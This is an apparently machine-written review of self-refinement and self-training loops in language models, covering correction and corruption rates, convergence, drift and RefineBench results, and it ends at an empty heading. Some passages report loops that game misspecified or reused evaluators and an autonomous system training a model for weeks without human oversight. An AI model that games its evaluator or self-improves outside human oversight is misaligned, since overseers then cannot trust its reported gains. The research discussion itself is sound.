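# Self-refinement and self-training in AI: when repeated loops keep a system faithful to its origin and when they corrupt it

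## Refinement loops and the meanings of fidelity

An AI system can help improve itself by criticising and rewriting its own answers, learning from material it generated, or helping engineers build its successor. In each case, the system's output is fed back as input, forming a feedback loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on such loops from 2024 to 2026, about three quarters of which appeared in 2026.

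Some people expect each pass of a refinement loop to bring a system closer to what its makers intended, while others expect each pass to add errors that carry over into the next. To test either view, we need to know what a given loop changes, what determines whether a change counts as an improvement, and what the system is supposed to be getting closer to.

### How a language model produces an answer

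A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a toy example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the candidates are "cat" with probability 0.659, "ball" with 0.242 and "car" with 0.099. The software adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most probable one. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If the figures above hold at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86 and a temperature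 of 2 lowers it to about 0.50.

Because of this sampling, a model can give different answers to the same question. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its tries has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.7⁵). Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, while inference, the ordinary use of a trained model, applies the weights that training produced.

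An evaluator is whatever decides that one output or version is better than another. It may be a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a second model acting as judge, or a person. The loop has outside feedback when the evaluator's verdict carries information that does not come from the model that produced the output. Chen, Wang and Qu define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a version of itself, or of its outputs, that is better according to some evaluator. If the evaluator measures something slightly different from what people wanted, the loop will make the system better at that instead. Bengio and colleagues use the term "goal misspecification" for an objective that imperfectly represents the developer's real goal.

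### What each loop changes and what it leaves behind

Self-refinement does not change the model's weights. The model writes a draft, criticises it, and writes a new draft using the criticism. Only text carries over between rounds, and the model retains nothing after the task. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) applies a strict standard here: behaviour that gets better within one episode, for example through replanning, ends with the episode and is no evidence that the robot has improved. Self-refinement without outside feedback is called intrinsic self-correction. With or without that feedback, a revision can make an output better or worse. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that a revision makes right, and the corruption rate is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong.

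In self-training, the model produces answers, scores or targets, an evaluator usually selects among them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the selected outputs more probable. Because the changed weights carry over to later tasks, an error that passes selection persists just as a gain does, and it can shape the data for the next round. An update may also teach the model nothing new and only shift probability toward outputs it already rated highly, which researchers call sharpening.

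Some systems fall between these two. They keep the weights frozen but save notes, prompts or code from one task to the next. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, count both these saved items and weight updates as persistent change because they affect later tasks.

A successor is a later version of a system that an earlier version helped to build or train. Models already do parts of this work. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists generating training data, evaluating checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model) and steering training runs, and adds that a successor may inherit its predecessor's objectives and preferences. Even when the successor has entirely new weights, the earlier model influences it by choosing which data to include, which tests to trust and which code to run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves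 the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, a point the company said it had not reached.

Other writers use that term more loosely, and a loop can run for a long time without being recursive in any strong sense. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. A model that updates its memory a thousand times under one unchanging rule fails this test. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar distinction in 2015 between weak self-improvement, which optimises within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve.

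### What a system can be faithful to

Fidelity to origin is how well a system's later outputs or versions match a stated starting point. The starting point needs to be stated because at least three are in use, and the same loop can be faithful to one and unfaithful to another.

A system can be faithful to its task or source text, and translation makes this kind of fidelity fairly easy to measure. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models revise literary translations in seven language pairs for up to four rounds, and scored accuracy separately from fluency, style and terminology. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to improve its translations, its overall score rose by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale and its fluency by 2.6, while accuracy fell by 0.2. When they asked it to polish the translated prose while keeping the meaning, fluency rose by 2.0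 and accuracy fell by 3.8. Asking it to improve accuracy raised accuracy by 1.0. A judge model produced these scores, but human readers saw the same pattern: 98% preferred the revised versions for fluency, while opinions on meaning were far more mixed. Tan and colleagues conclude that revision moves a text toward wording to which the revising model assigns high probability, and does little to repair specific errors. Literary prose may invite more polishing than a contract or a manual, so the size of the effect could well differ for other kinds of text.

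A system can also be faithful to its original data. A model trained on its own output is faithful in this sense if it still produces the range of things that the human-made data contained, in roughly the same proportions. Judging this requires many outputs, because a model that has lost every rare dialect may still write flawless sentences. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model-made data.

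The hardest origin to check is the values that the designers intended, since there is no document to compare the output with. It is also unclear whose values count, because misalignment, as Bengio and colleagues note, can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Drift is a gradual change in a system's values, or in how well it follows instructions, across the rounds of a loop. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, treat it as a risk of repeated self-modification that is subtle enough to need dedicated monitoring.

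An invented case shows how a loop can improve one kind of fidelity while reducing others. Suppose a hospital uses a model to turn doctors' notes into leaflets for patients. Nurses wrote the original training leaflets, about one in ten of them as questions and answers, because some patients find that format easier. Every month the model writes new leaflets, an automatic checker keeps the ones that contain every instruction in the doctor's note, and engineers train the model on those. After six months the share of leaflets that omit an instruction has dropped from 8% to 1%, so the leaflets match the notes more closely. But the checker looks for the note's own wording, which question-and-answer leaflets tend to rephrase, and that format has almost vanished. Copying the doctor's wording is also the surest way to pass the checker, so the leaflets now warn of "haematuria" where the nurses wrote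 "blood in your urine". As a result, fewer patients understand their treatment, even though the hospital created the leaflets to help them do so.

### Convergence, consistency and accuracy

A refinement loop starts with a text x₀ and produces a text xₜ after t rounds. It has converged when xₜ₊₁ is practically the same as xₜ. Fidelity is how well xₜ agrees with x₀ or another stated origin, which is not part of the condition for convergence. Consistency means that separate runs from the same start end with the same result. Accuracy is how well the output agrees with the facts. For example, a translator who silently corrects a wrong date is accurate about the date but unfaithful to the source.

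So a loop can settle on a wrong answer. A model might compute 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408 and repeat the mistake whenever it checks its work. If it returns 398 in every later round and every fresh run, it has converged and is perfectly consistent.

Researchers have studied the same thing in longer texts with versions of the telephone game, in which one model passes a message to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts along such chains. They found that the texts tend to move toward certain states, called attractors, and that the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. A text that has reached an attractor looks stable, but its stability may reflect the models' biases more than the original. Not all chains stabilize, however. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language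 Models* (2026), texts that a model repeatedly paraphrased or translated could diverge or fall into cycles. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that small changes in phrasing, meaning and fact added up to progressive drift from the source, which temperature control and restrictive prompts reduced but did not eliminate.

The amount of drift an experiment finds depends partly on the instructions given to the models. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a test with 20 seed texts and 15 hand-offs per chain, in which a similarity score measures how much of the message survives. One condition tells the models to pass the message on as accurately as possible, and another only tells them to relay it, because the stricter wording may make messages look more durable than they are. Similarity scores can also understate drift, since changing a single number can ruin a message but barely lower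 the score.

### Fixed and changing evaluators

The central division in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey is between bounded and open-ended loops. A bounded loop improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while an open-ended loop also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded.

A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable, so 85 in round ten means the same as 85 in round one. But the scores can still mislead, because a loop that repeatedly picks the top scorer favors variants that were lucky on the test. If twenty variants of a system each truly answer 70% of questions correctly, and their errors on a 200-question test are independent, the best of them will score about 76% on average. A loop that adopts that variant will record a six-point gain even though the system has not improved. *When Is Enough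 Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) warns of this kind of overfitting to a reused validation signal. The test may also fail to measure the intended ability. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests while the robot never completed the target task. They propose separating the signal that guides the loop from an audit, which uses tasks that played no part in selecting changes and a grader that does not share the first evaluator's systematic errors.

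When the evaluator can change, a rising score doesn't necessarily mean that the outputs are better. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) observes that, inside the loop, better capability and a new definition of success produce the same number. If a score climbs from 70 to 85, the outputs may have improved or the grading may have become more lenient. Grading the old outputs with the new evaluator and the new outputs with the old one can show which happened, but this is impossible if the old outputs and the old evaluator have both been discarded.

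There are nevertheless good reasons to let an evaluator change. A benchmark that separated strong systems from weak ones last year may no longer do so, and a stable, honest loop can keep optimising an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. Chen, Wang and Qu call this frame lock-in and point out that the loop's own measurements will not reveal it. They also describe a case in which revising the criteria helped. A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system, ran the later training stages of a language model for several weeks without human involvement. Partway through, it detected that candidates were setting records on its development metric without improving on an external target, and from then on it treated a high score on that metric as evidence against a candidate. It could make this correction because the external target had not changed.

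### The claim of recursive assurance

The hopeful view of these loops is that repeated self-examination and self-improvement make a system more faithful to its origin, so the number of rounds it has completed is a reason to trust it. This claim can be called "recursive assurance", though that is not an established term. *Recursive Alignment*, a personal essay by hiveism, describes a related idea, in which hypothetical AI systems apply the process of aligning goals to that process itself and so keep one another aligned in a self-reinforcing way.

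Recursive assurance claims more than that some loops work, which nobody disputes. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees through thousands of small corrections, but only because its thermometer is right. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, the same corrections will hold the room at 17. Defenders of recursive assurance therefore have to show either that repetition itself helps keep a system faithful, or that self-improving systems start with an accurate way to measure their errors and keep it.

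Published research seldom includes the relevant experiments. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used to select changes, and 22% audited two or more reruns of the whole loop, which is necessary to distinguish a dependable process from one lucky run. Twenty-six studies claimed that the procedure for making improvements had itself got better, but only four tested this directly by applying the earlier and later procedures to the same starting system with the same budget and comparing the results. Even a favourable result would concern performance on tasks, and a system can get better at its tasks while moving away from what its designers wanted.

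## Correction and corruption rates across repeated revision

One way to test whether repetition alone keeps a system on course is to have a model repeatedly revise its answers to questions with known right answers. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a round of revision changes accuracy only by correcting wrong answers and corrupting right ones. The rates of correction and corruption determine the effect of one round and, if they stay constant, the effect of any number of rounds.

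### One round of revision

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It then revises all its answers, with a correction rate of 30% and a corruption rate of 5%. The revision corrects 90 of the 300 wrong answers and corrupts 35 of the 700 right ones. That leaves 755 right answers, a gain of 5.5 percentage points.

In general, let p₀ be the accuracy before the revision, p₁ the accuracy after it, c the correction rate and γ the corruption rate. Wrong answers make up 1 − p₀ of the total, and the revision fixes a share c of them. Right answers make up p₀, and the revision spoils a share γ of them. So:

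p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This equation only tallies right and wrong answers and does not explain how models revise. It holds exactly for any set of questions, as long as the same rule is used to grade answers before and after revision.

Accuracy rises when the first term on the right is larger than the second, which we can rearrange as:

c/γ > p₀/(1 − p₀)

The right-hand side is the ratio of right to wrong answers before the revision. At 75% accuracy it is 3, so the model has to correct errors at more than three times the rate at which it corrupts right answers. At 95% accuracy it is 19. The reviser in the example has a ratio of 6, which is high enough at 70% accuracy but far too low at 95%. Given 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, it would correct 15 and corrupt about 48, lowering accuracy by more than three points. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that at 95% accuracy,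 a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the model corrects every error.

Two results from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each fixed 35.0% of its errors. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 points, because only 17% of its first answers had been right. The larger model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones but lost 1.1 points, because it had started at 89%. The models and tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but choosing which model to revise by corruption rate alone would have meant choosing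 the one that lost accuracy. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

Stronger models may fix a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models fixed 26.8% of their errors without outside help, while DeepSeek, which started at 94% accuracy, fixed 16.7%. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are "deeper" and harder to correct. At DeepSeek's rates, revision raises accuracy only if the model changes fewer than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

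A better method of checking can raise the correction rate without doing more damage. *BiVerify* (2026) compares three methods of checking and revising mathematical answers, all starting from the same 543 right answers and 647 wrong ones. Each method made about 4% of the right answers wrong. The paper's own method fixed 40.3% of the wrong answers, while the other two fixed 9.4% and 12.2%. The net gains were 239, 41 and 56 right answers, respectively. However, if the paper's method kept the same rates on a model that was already 95% accurate, it would lower accuracy by about two points.

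Many published experiments report only accuracy before and after revision, which is not enough to calculate the correction and corruption rates. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 GSM8K problems and went from 191 right to 183. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the revision corrected between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. In another condition of the same experiment, GPT-4 revised only the answers the researchers knew were wrong, and its score rose from 191 to 195. Since it revised no right answers, it must have corrected exactly four wrong ones.

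### What goes into the rates

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two factors for systems that rewrite only the claims a checker has flagged as wrong. The correction rate is the share of errors the checker flags, multiplied by the share of those the rewrite repairs. The corruption rate is the share of correct claims the checker flags, multiplied by the share of those the rewrite breaks. If a checker flags 60% of errors and 10% of correct claims, and the rewriter repairs half of the flagged errors and breaks half of the flagged correct claims, the result is the 30% correction rate and 5% corruption rate of the earlier example.

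The split helps explain why better error detection can fail to improve accuracy. A model that never learned an obscure fact will rarely produce it on a second attempt, even with a reliable signal that the first was wrong. But when a model revises every answer, it can correct more errors than it detects. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them on revision.

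The rates also depend on what the model reads before it revises. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, then had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Llama solved 419 problems (83.8%) on its own. After reading Mistral's solutions, it fixed 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Mistral solved 173 problems (34.6%) on its own. After reading Llama's solutions, it fixed 263 of its 327 errors and changed only 10 correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose to 85.2%.

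Starting accuracy accounts for only part of this contrast, since the rates were also very different: Llama corrected 39.5% and corrupted 27.2%, while Mistral corrected 80.4% and corrupted 5.8%. This is probably because Mistral was reading mostly correct solutions and Llama mostly incorrect ones, though we can't determine from the counts alone why a model changed an answer. Reitich concludes that the rates describe a whole set-up, including the task, the instructions, the information supplied and the rule for success, rather than fixed properties of a model.

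Extra material did similar damage in programming. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write programs for 960 tasks from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. When Llama revised those 357 given only the task and its own program, 28 stopped passing. When the prompt also included material that Mistral had generated to help, 100 stopped passing. Eighty-three programs failed only with the helper material, and 11 failed only without it.

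This experiment measured only corruption, because every program in it worked at the start. The helper material might also have fixed some of the 603 programs that had failed. Revision with the helper would have had to fix more than 100 of them, or about one in six, for Llama to end up with more working programs than if it had revised nothing.

### Many rounds at constant rates

Now suppose that the model goes on revising its own revisions, and that c and γ stay the same in every round. If p(t) is the accuracy after t rounds, the next round keeps a share 1 − γ of the right answers and adds a share c of the wrong ones:

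p(t+1) = (1 − γ)p(t) + c(1 − p(t)) = c + (1 − c − γ)p(t)

Accuracy stops changing when a round spoils as many answers as it fixes. Setting p(t+1) equal to p(t) gives the level at which this happens:

p* = c/(c + γ)

Subtracting p* from both sides of the equation for p(t+1) shows that each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and its limit, p*, by 1 − c − γ. With c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, p* is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857, and each round reduces the distance to 65% of its previous value.

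| Rounds completed | Starting at 70% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 85.5% | 85.8% |

The two loops begin 25 points apart in accuracy but differ by about a third of a point after ten rounds, so it is then almost impossible to tell from a loop's accuracy where it began. The same reviser has greatly improved the loop that started lower and removed most of the other's advantage.

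The limit is also the break-even point from the previous calculation, written in another form. A round raises accuracy exactly when the current accuracy is below c/(c + γ), so a loop that starts above its limit loses accuracy in every round. The number of completed rounds is not by itself a good reason to trust a loop. It indicates roughly how close the loop is to its limit, but whether that limit is 99% or 60% depends entirely on the two rates.

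Individual answers can keep changing after accuracy levels off. At 85.7% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the reviser in the example still corrects about 43 wrong answers in every round and corrupts about 43 right ones. A user who asks one question may therefore get a right or a wrong answer depending on when the loop stops.

If the corruption rate is zero, any correction rate above zero eventually takes accuracy to 100%. If both rates are zero, the loop preserves its starting answers, including the mistakes. If the two rates add up to more than 1, as they could for a model that reverses most of its answers whenever someone questions them, accuracy alternates above and below the limit as it approaches it.

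### Testing the curve

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same curve in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and compared it with results from real models. Their two measures, which they had introduced in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, are the reviser's "confidence level", the chance that it keeps a right answer (1 − γ), and its "critique score", the chance that it fixes a wrong one (c). For eight models and eight datasets, they estimated both from a single round of revision, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and then ran the five rounds. The prompt only asked the question again. The predicted and actual curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it.

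They also tested whether initial accuracy affects final accuracy. They started Llama3-8B-Instruct at accuracies of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% by supplying a chosen mix of right and wrong first answers. Accuracy converged to the same final value each time, even when every first answer was right. When they protected right answers from further revision, which sets the corruption rate to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, as the formula predicts.

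These experiments support the constant-rate model, but under conditions that favour it. In each round the reviser received only the latest answer, with no record of earlier attempts, so there was little to make its behaviour change over time. All eight language models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and five have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, arrived independently at the same break-even condition in 2026 and applied it to newer models. They used GSM8K, the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, and StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Only three models avoided losing accuracy when they revised their own answers: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and four others got worse. (The stated total is seven models, though these groups add up to eight.)

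The two groups differed in their corruption rate, which was below 0.5% for the models that held steady or improved. This is not a general threshold, since Llama-3.1-8B gained 25 points in Zhang's experiment while corrupting 19% of its right answers. But an accurate model that seldom fixes its mistakes needs a corruption rate of about 0.5% or less to break even. At 95% accuracy and a correction rate of 10%, for instance, the corruption rate has to stay below 0.53%.

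Liu and Meng then changed the prompt to make the model verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can lower the score by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The new prompt made almost no difference to models whose corruption rates were already below the 0.5% threshold. Liu and Meng also tried a method that stops the loop early when further revision looks harmful. It worked, but having the models state their confidence lowered scores by 3.8 points.

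GPT-4o-mini's small gain fits the accounting identity. When the corruption rate is zero, accuracy changes by (1 − p₀)c, which is close to zero if the model rarely corrects an error. Liu and Meng therefore think that a prompt can prevent revision from doing harm, but that substantial gains require a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

### When the rates change

The accounting identity holds for any single round, but the long-run limit also requires the correction and corruption rates to stay constant across rounds, which is doubtful for several reasons.

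A model can fix its wrong answers to some questions more easily than others. Suppose it has given 100 wrong answers, and in each round it has a 60% chance of fixing each of 50 of them and no chance of fixing the other 50. Suppose also that it never changes a right answer to a wrong one. In the first round it fixes about 30, so the measured correction rate is 30%. Of the 70 errors left, only about 20 are fixable, and it fixes about 12 of those in the second round, or 17% of the 70. In the third round the rate is about 8%. The constant-rate formula predicts that accuracy will reach 100%, but the 50 unfixable errors will remain after any number of rounds.

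Something similar seems to happen in code repair, where *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports that whether a model recovers from a failed program depends overwhelmingly on the task. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that progress across revisions also differed between kinds of writing task. They gave 19 models up to eight revisions to meet requirements such as an exact word count, and a program listed every remaining violation after each attempt. The loop stopped at the first success, so no model could spoil a text that already met the requirements. Several models kept improving into the later rounds when they had to hit an exact length, but when they had to put particular words in particular places, most of the progress came early and many models then levelled off.

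Differences between questions do less to weaken the prediction that the starting point stops mattering. If each question has its own constant rates, accuracy on each approaches its own limit, and the average of those limits is the same wherever the loop began. The exceptions are questions on which the model never changes its answer. Zhang recorded an extreme case in which OLMo-3-7B answered the same 533 GSM8K questions correctly before and after revision, so the loop stayed faithful to its starting point without correcting any errors. The procedure kept the first answer unless the model's output explicitly requested a change.

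The mix of questions also matters when researchers use rates from one test to predict accuracy on another. Reitich measured the rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new set had the same mix of levels, predictions from a single pair of average rates were off by less than one point. For new sets with only one level, those predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 when each level had its own rates.

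If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to revise only where it is likely to help. Zhang trained classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence, and reports mixed, exploratory results. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer but reached 86.0% when a classifier chose which to revise. On Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer but stayed at 56.1% with the classifier.

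Small changes to the prompt can also change the rates. Zhang tested five wordings of the revision request on 11 models, using the same first answers to BoolQ questions each time. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed harder for a different answer increased corruptions more than corrections.

The order of the candidate answers can also affect correction and corruption rates. In another of Reitich's experiments, a judge model chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems, with the original answer listed first. Shuffling the same candidates raised the estimated correction rate from 25.5% to 34.9% and the corruption rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. Accuracy fell by only five answers, from 79.5% to 77.0%, so the before-and-after scores would have revealed little about how much the judge's choices had changed.

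The third source of variation is the history of the loop. The two-state model assumes that the effect of a revision depends only on whether the current answer is right, not on how it was reached. Reitich tested this by running two different revision steps in a row and comparing the result with a prediction based on each step's separate rates. The prediction was close on average, but for some groups of problems a predicted probability was off by as much as 13 percentage points.

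The longer a loop runs, the more its earlier rounds can affect the correction and corruption rates. An earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines both rates separately for each round, which allows them to change. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became less and less able to recognise the right answers still in the loop, though overall they corrected more answers than they corrupted. Selection may explain part of the decline. If an answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it, the right answers that remain are ones the model has already misjudged at least once.

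Jiang and colleagues found that failing models often returned to an exact copy of a text they had already produced, and that models that did this were much less likely to succeed later. Two equally wrong drafts can therefore differ in how likely they are to lead to a correct one, depending on whether the model has written them before. Deleting the earlier conversation but keeping the current draft and feedback changed how often models stopped repeating themselves, but did not reliably increase how many reached a correct text.

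## Self-correction without outside feedback

In the writing experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a program told the models exactly which requirements each draft had missed. A person who asks a chatbot to check its answer rarely gives such useful feedback. Without it, the model has only its own draft and what it learned in training, so its correction rate depends heavily on whether it can find its own mistakes.

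### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Suppose a model adds up a restaurant bill and gets £74 instead of £64 because it counted a £10 starter twice. It may notice that £74 looks too high, and so detect an error, without locating the double-counted starter. To repair the error, it has to produce the right total. It can also repair an error it never detected, because it may get £64 just by adding up the bill again, with no sign that the first total was wrong. This is presumably how Claude corrected more errors than it detected in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*.

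*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, traces the simplest self-correction methods to the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. The hypothesis is plausible for some tasks. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Finding a combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes a line of arithmetic. The hypothesis is less plausible for facts, because a model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty can check it only against the same faulty memory.

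Evidence conflicts on whether telling a model where its error is helps the model correct it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, three models each answered 500 grade-school maths problems and made 346 errors between them. Hints about the location of an error made all three models worse at correcting it. But *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, which found that models could correct errors once they knew the location. Inaccurate hints might explain the difference, and the first paper recommends repeating its test with locations marked by people. Repeated reflection worked much better than hints, and raised Claude's correction rate from 29% to 61%. That figure covers only answers that started out wrong, so it doesn't show how many right answers the same process would spoil.

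The same experiment produced the "accuracy-correction paradox", the finding that the strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors. The evidence is weak because that model, DeepSeek, made only 30 errors and corrected five of them. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is about 7% to 34%, which includes the two weaker models' rates of 27% and 29%. The hypothesis that strong models make "deeper" errors may still be right, but this experiment can't establish it.

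A model's explanation of its mistake is also weak evidence that it has located the error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six frontier models' explanations of their own errors with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. The explanations did not always match the behaviour.

### Why the early results conflicted

In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, an early method in which a model drafts, criticises and revises its own answer without extra training. Gains were large on tasks scored by a judge's preferences and small on reasoning tasks. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's average gain across tasks was 20%, with only modest improvement in maths even when it had external signals.

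*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024), however, found that reasoning accuracy fell when models revised their answers without correct answers to guide them. In the GPT-4 experiment described earlier, revision helped only when the researchers limited it to answers they knew were wrong. Doing that requires already having the correct answers, which makes the revision unnecessary.

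In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found that studies of self-correction often tested different claims under the same name. Some used the correct answers to guide revision, which the survey classes as unrealistic because those answers aren't available in ordinary use. Others started with needlessly poor first answers. For example, the first prompt might ask for a sentence using some of ten words, while only the feedback instructions say that all ten must appear. The revised sentence will score higher, but the first draft would have too if the model had known the rule. Kamoi and colleagues call a test fair only if the first answer is the best the model can produce with the information available to the reviser.

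Applying these standards, they found no reliable evidence that a model could improve its answers to general tasks just by prompting itself for feedback. The exceptions were tasks with unusually favourable properties, such as answers that split into separately checkable parts, and models trained on a large scale to correct answers. They identified producing the feedback as the bottleneck.

The two early results are compatible because a second pass can make a reply more pleasant to read without making a chain of reasoning more accurate. Similarly, in Tan and colleagues' translation experiment, revision improved fluency more than accuracy. Self-Refine's average also covered both kinds of task, so it is weak evidence about any single task.

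Chen, Wang and Qu report that papers on intrinsic self-correction have become rare, and that almost every new system in their survey connects its critique to something external, such as a program's output or a search result. As a result, unaided revision has been tested less on recent models than its wide use would suggest.

### RefineBench: revising with and without guidance

The broadest recent test is *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions for grading the answer. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of these questions and judged 96% of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and an answer passes only if it satisfies the whole checklist.

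The researchers gave 34 models up to five turns per problem, counting the first answer. In the unguided condition, each model decided whether to revise and what to change. In the guided condition, it received the checklist items that its last answer had failed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
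| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Across all 34 models, unguided revision changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. This strict score can miss partial progress, since an answer that goes from satisfying six items to nine still fails. But the gap between the last two columns is far too large for that to explain.

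Because the guided condition supplies a lot of help, Lee and colleagues also tested an intermediate one, in which they gave two models the full checklist without saying how to satisfy it. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 70.7% of problems after one revision and 75.8% by the fifth turn. Llama-3.1-70B went from 4.7% to 48.2%. When feedback could cover only half of the checklist items, models addressed those accurately but still struggled with the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models could make many of the repairs but could not identify what needed repair.

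That is probably right, but the models can learn more from the checklist than where their errors are. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may give away part of the answer. A law student who reads "Does the essay discuss the statute of limitations?" learns that the examiner expects that topic. The experiment lacks the comparison that Kamoi and colleagues would ask for, which is how well the models do if they have the checklist before writing their first answer. If they did about as well as when they use it to revise, the problem would be more that they don't know what the examiner wants than that they can't find their mistakes.

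Training a model to reason at length before answering helped a little. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 1.6 points over the five turns, while the reasoning version gained 1.4 but still finished lower, at 17.4% against 19.3%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro think for longer improved its answers but did not make its later revisions much more productive. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first turn and mostly confirmed its earlier answer.

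The results also varied by field. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both gained little in maths and statistics. GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern. So it's hard to conclude from these results that one field suits unaided revision better than another.

### Errors in the model's own text

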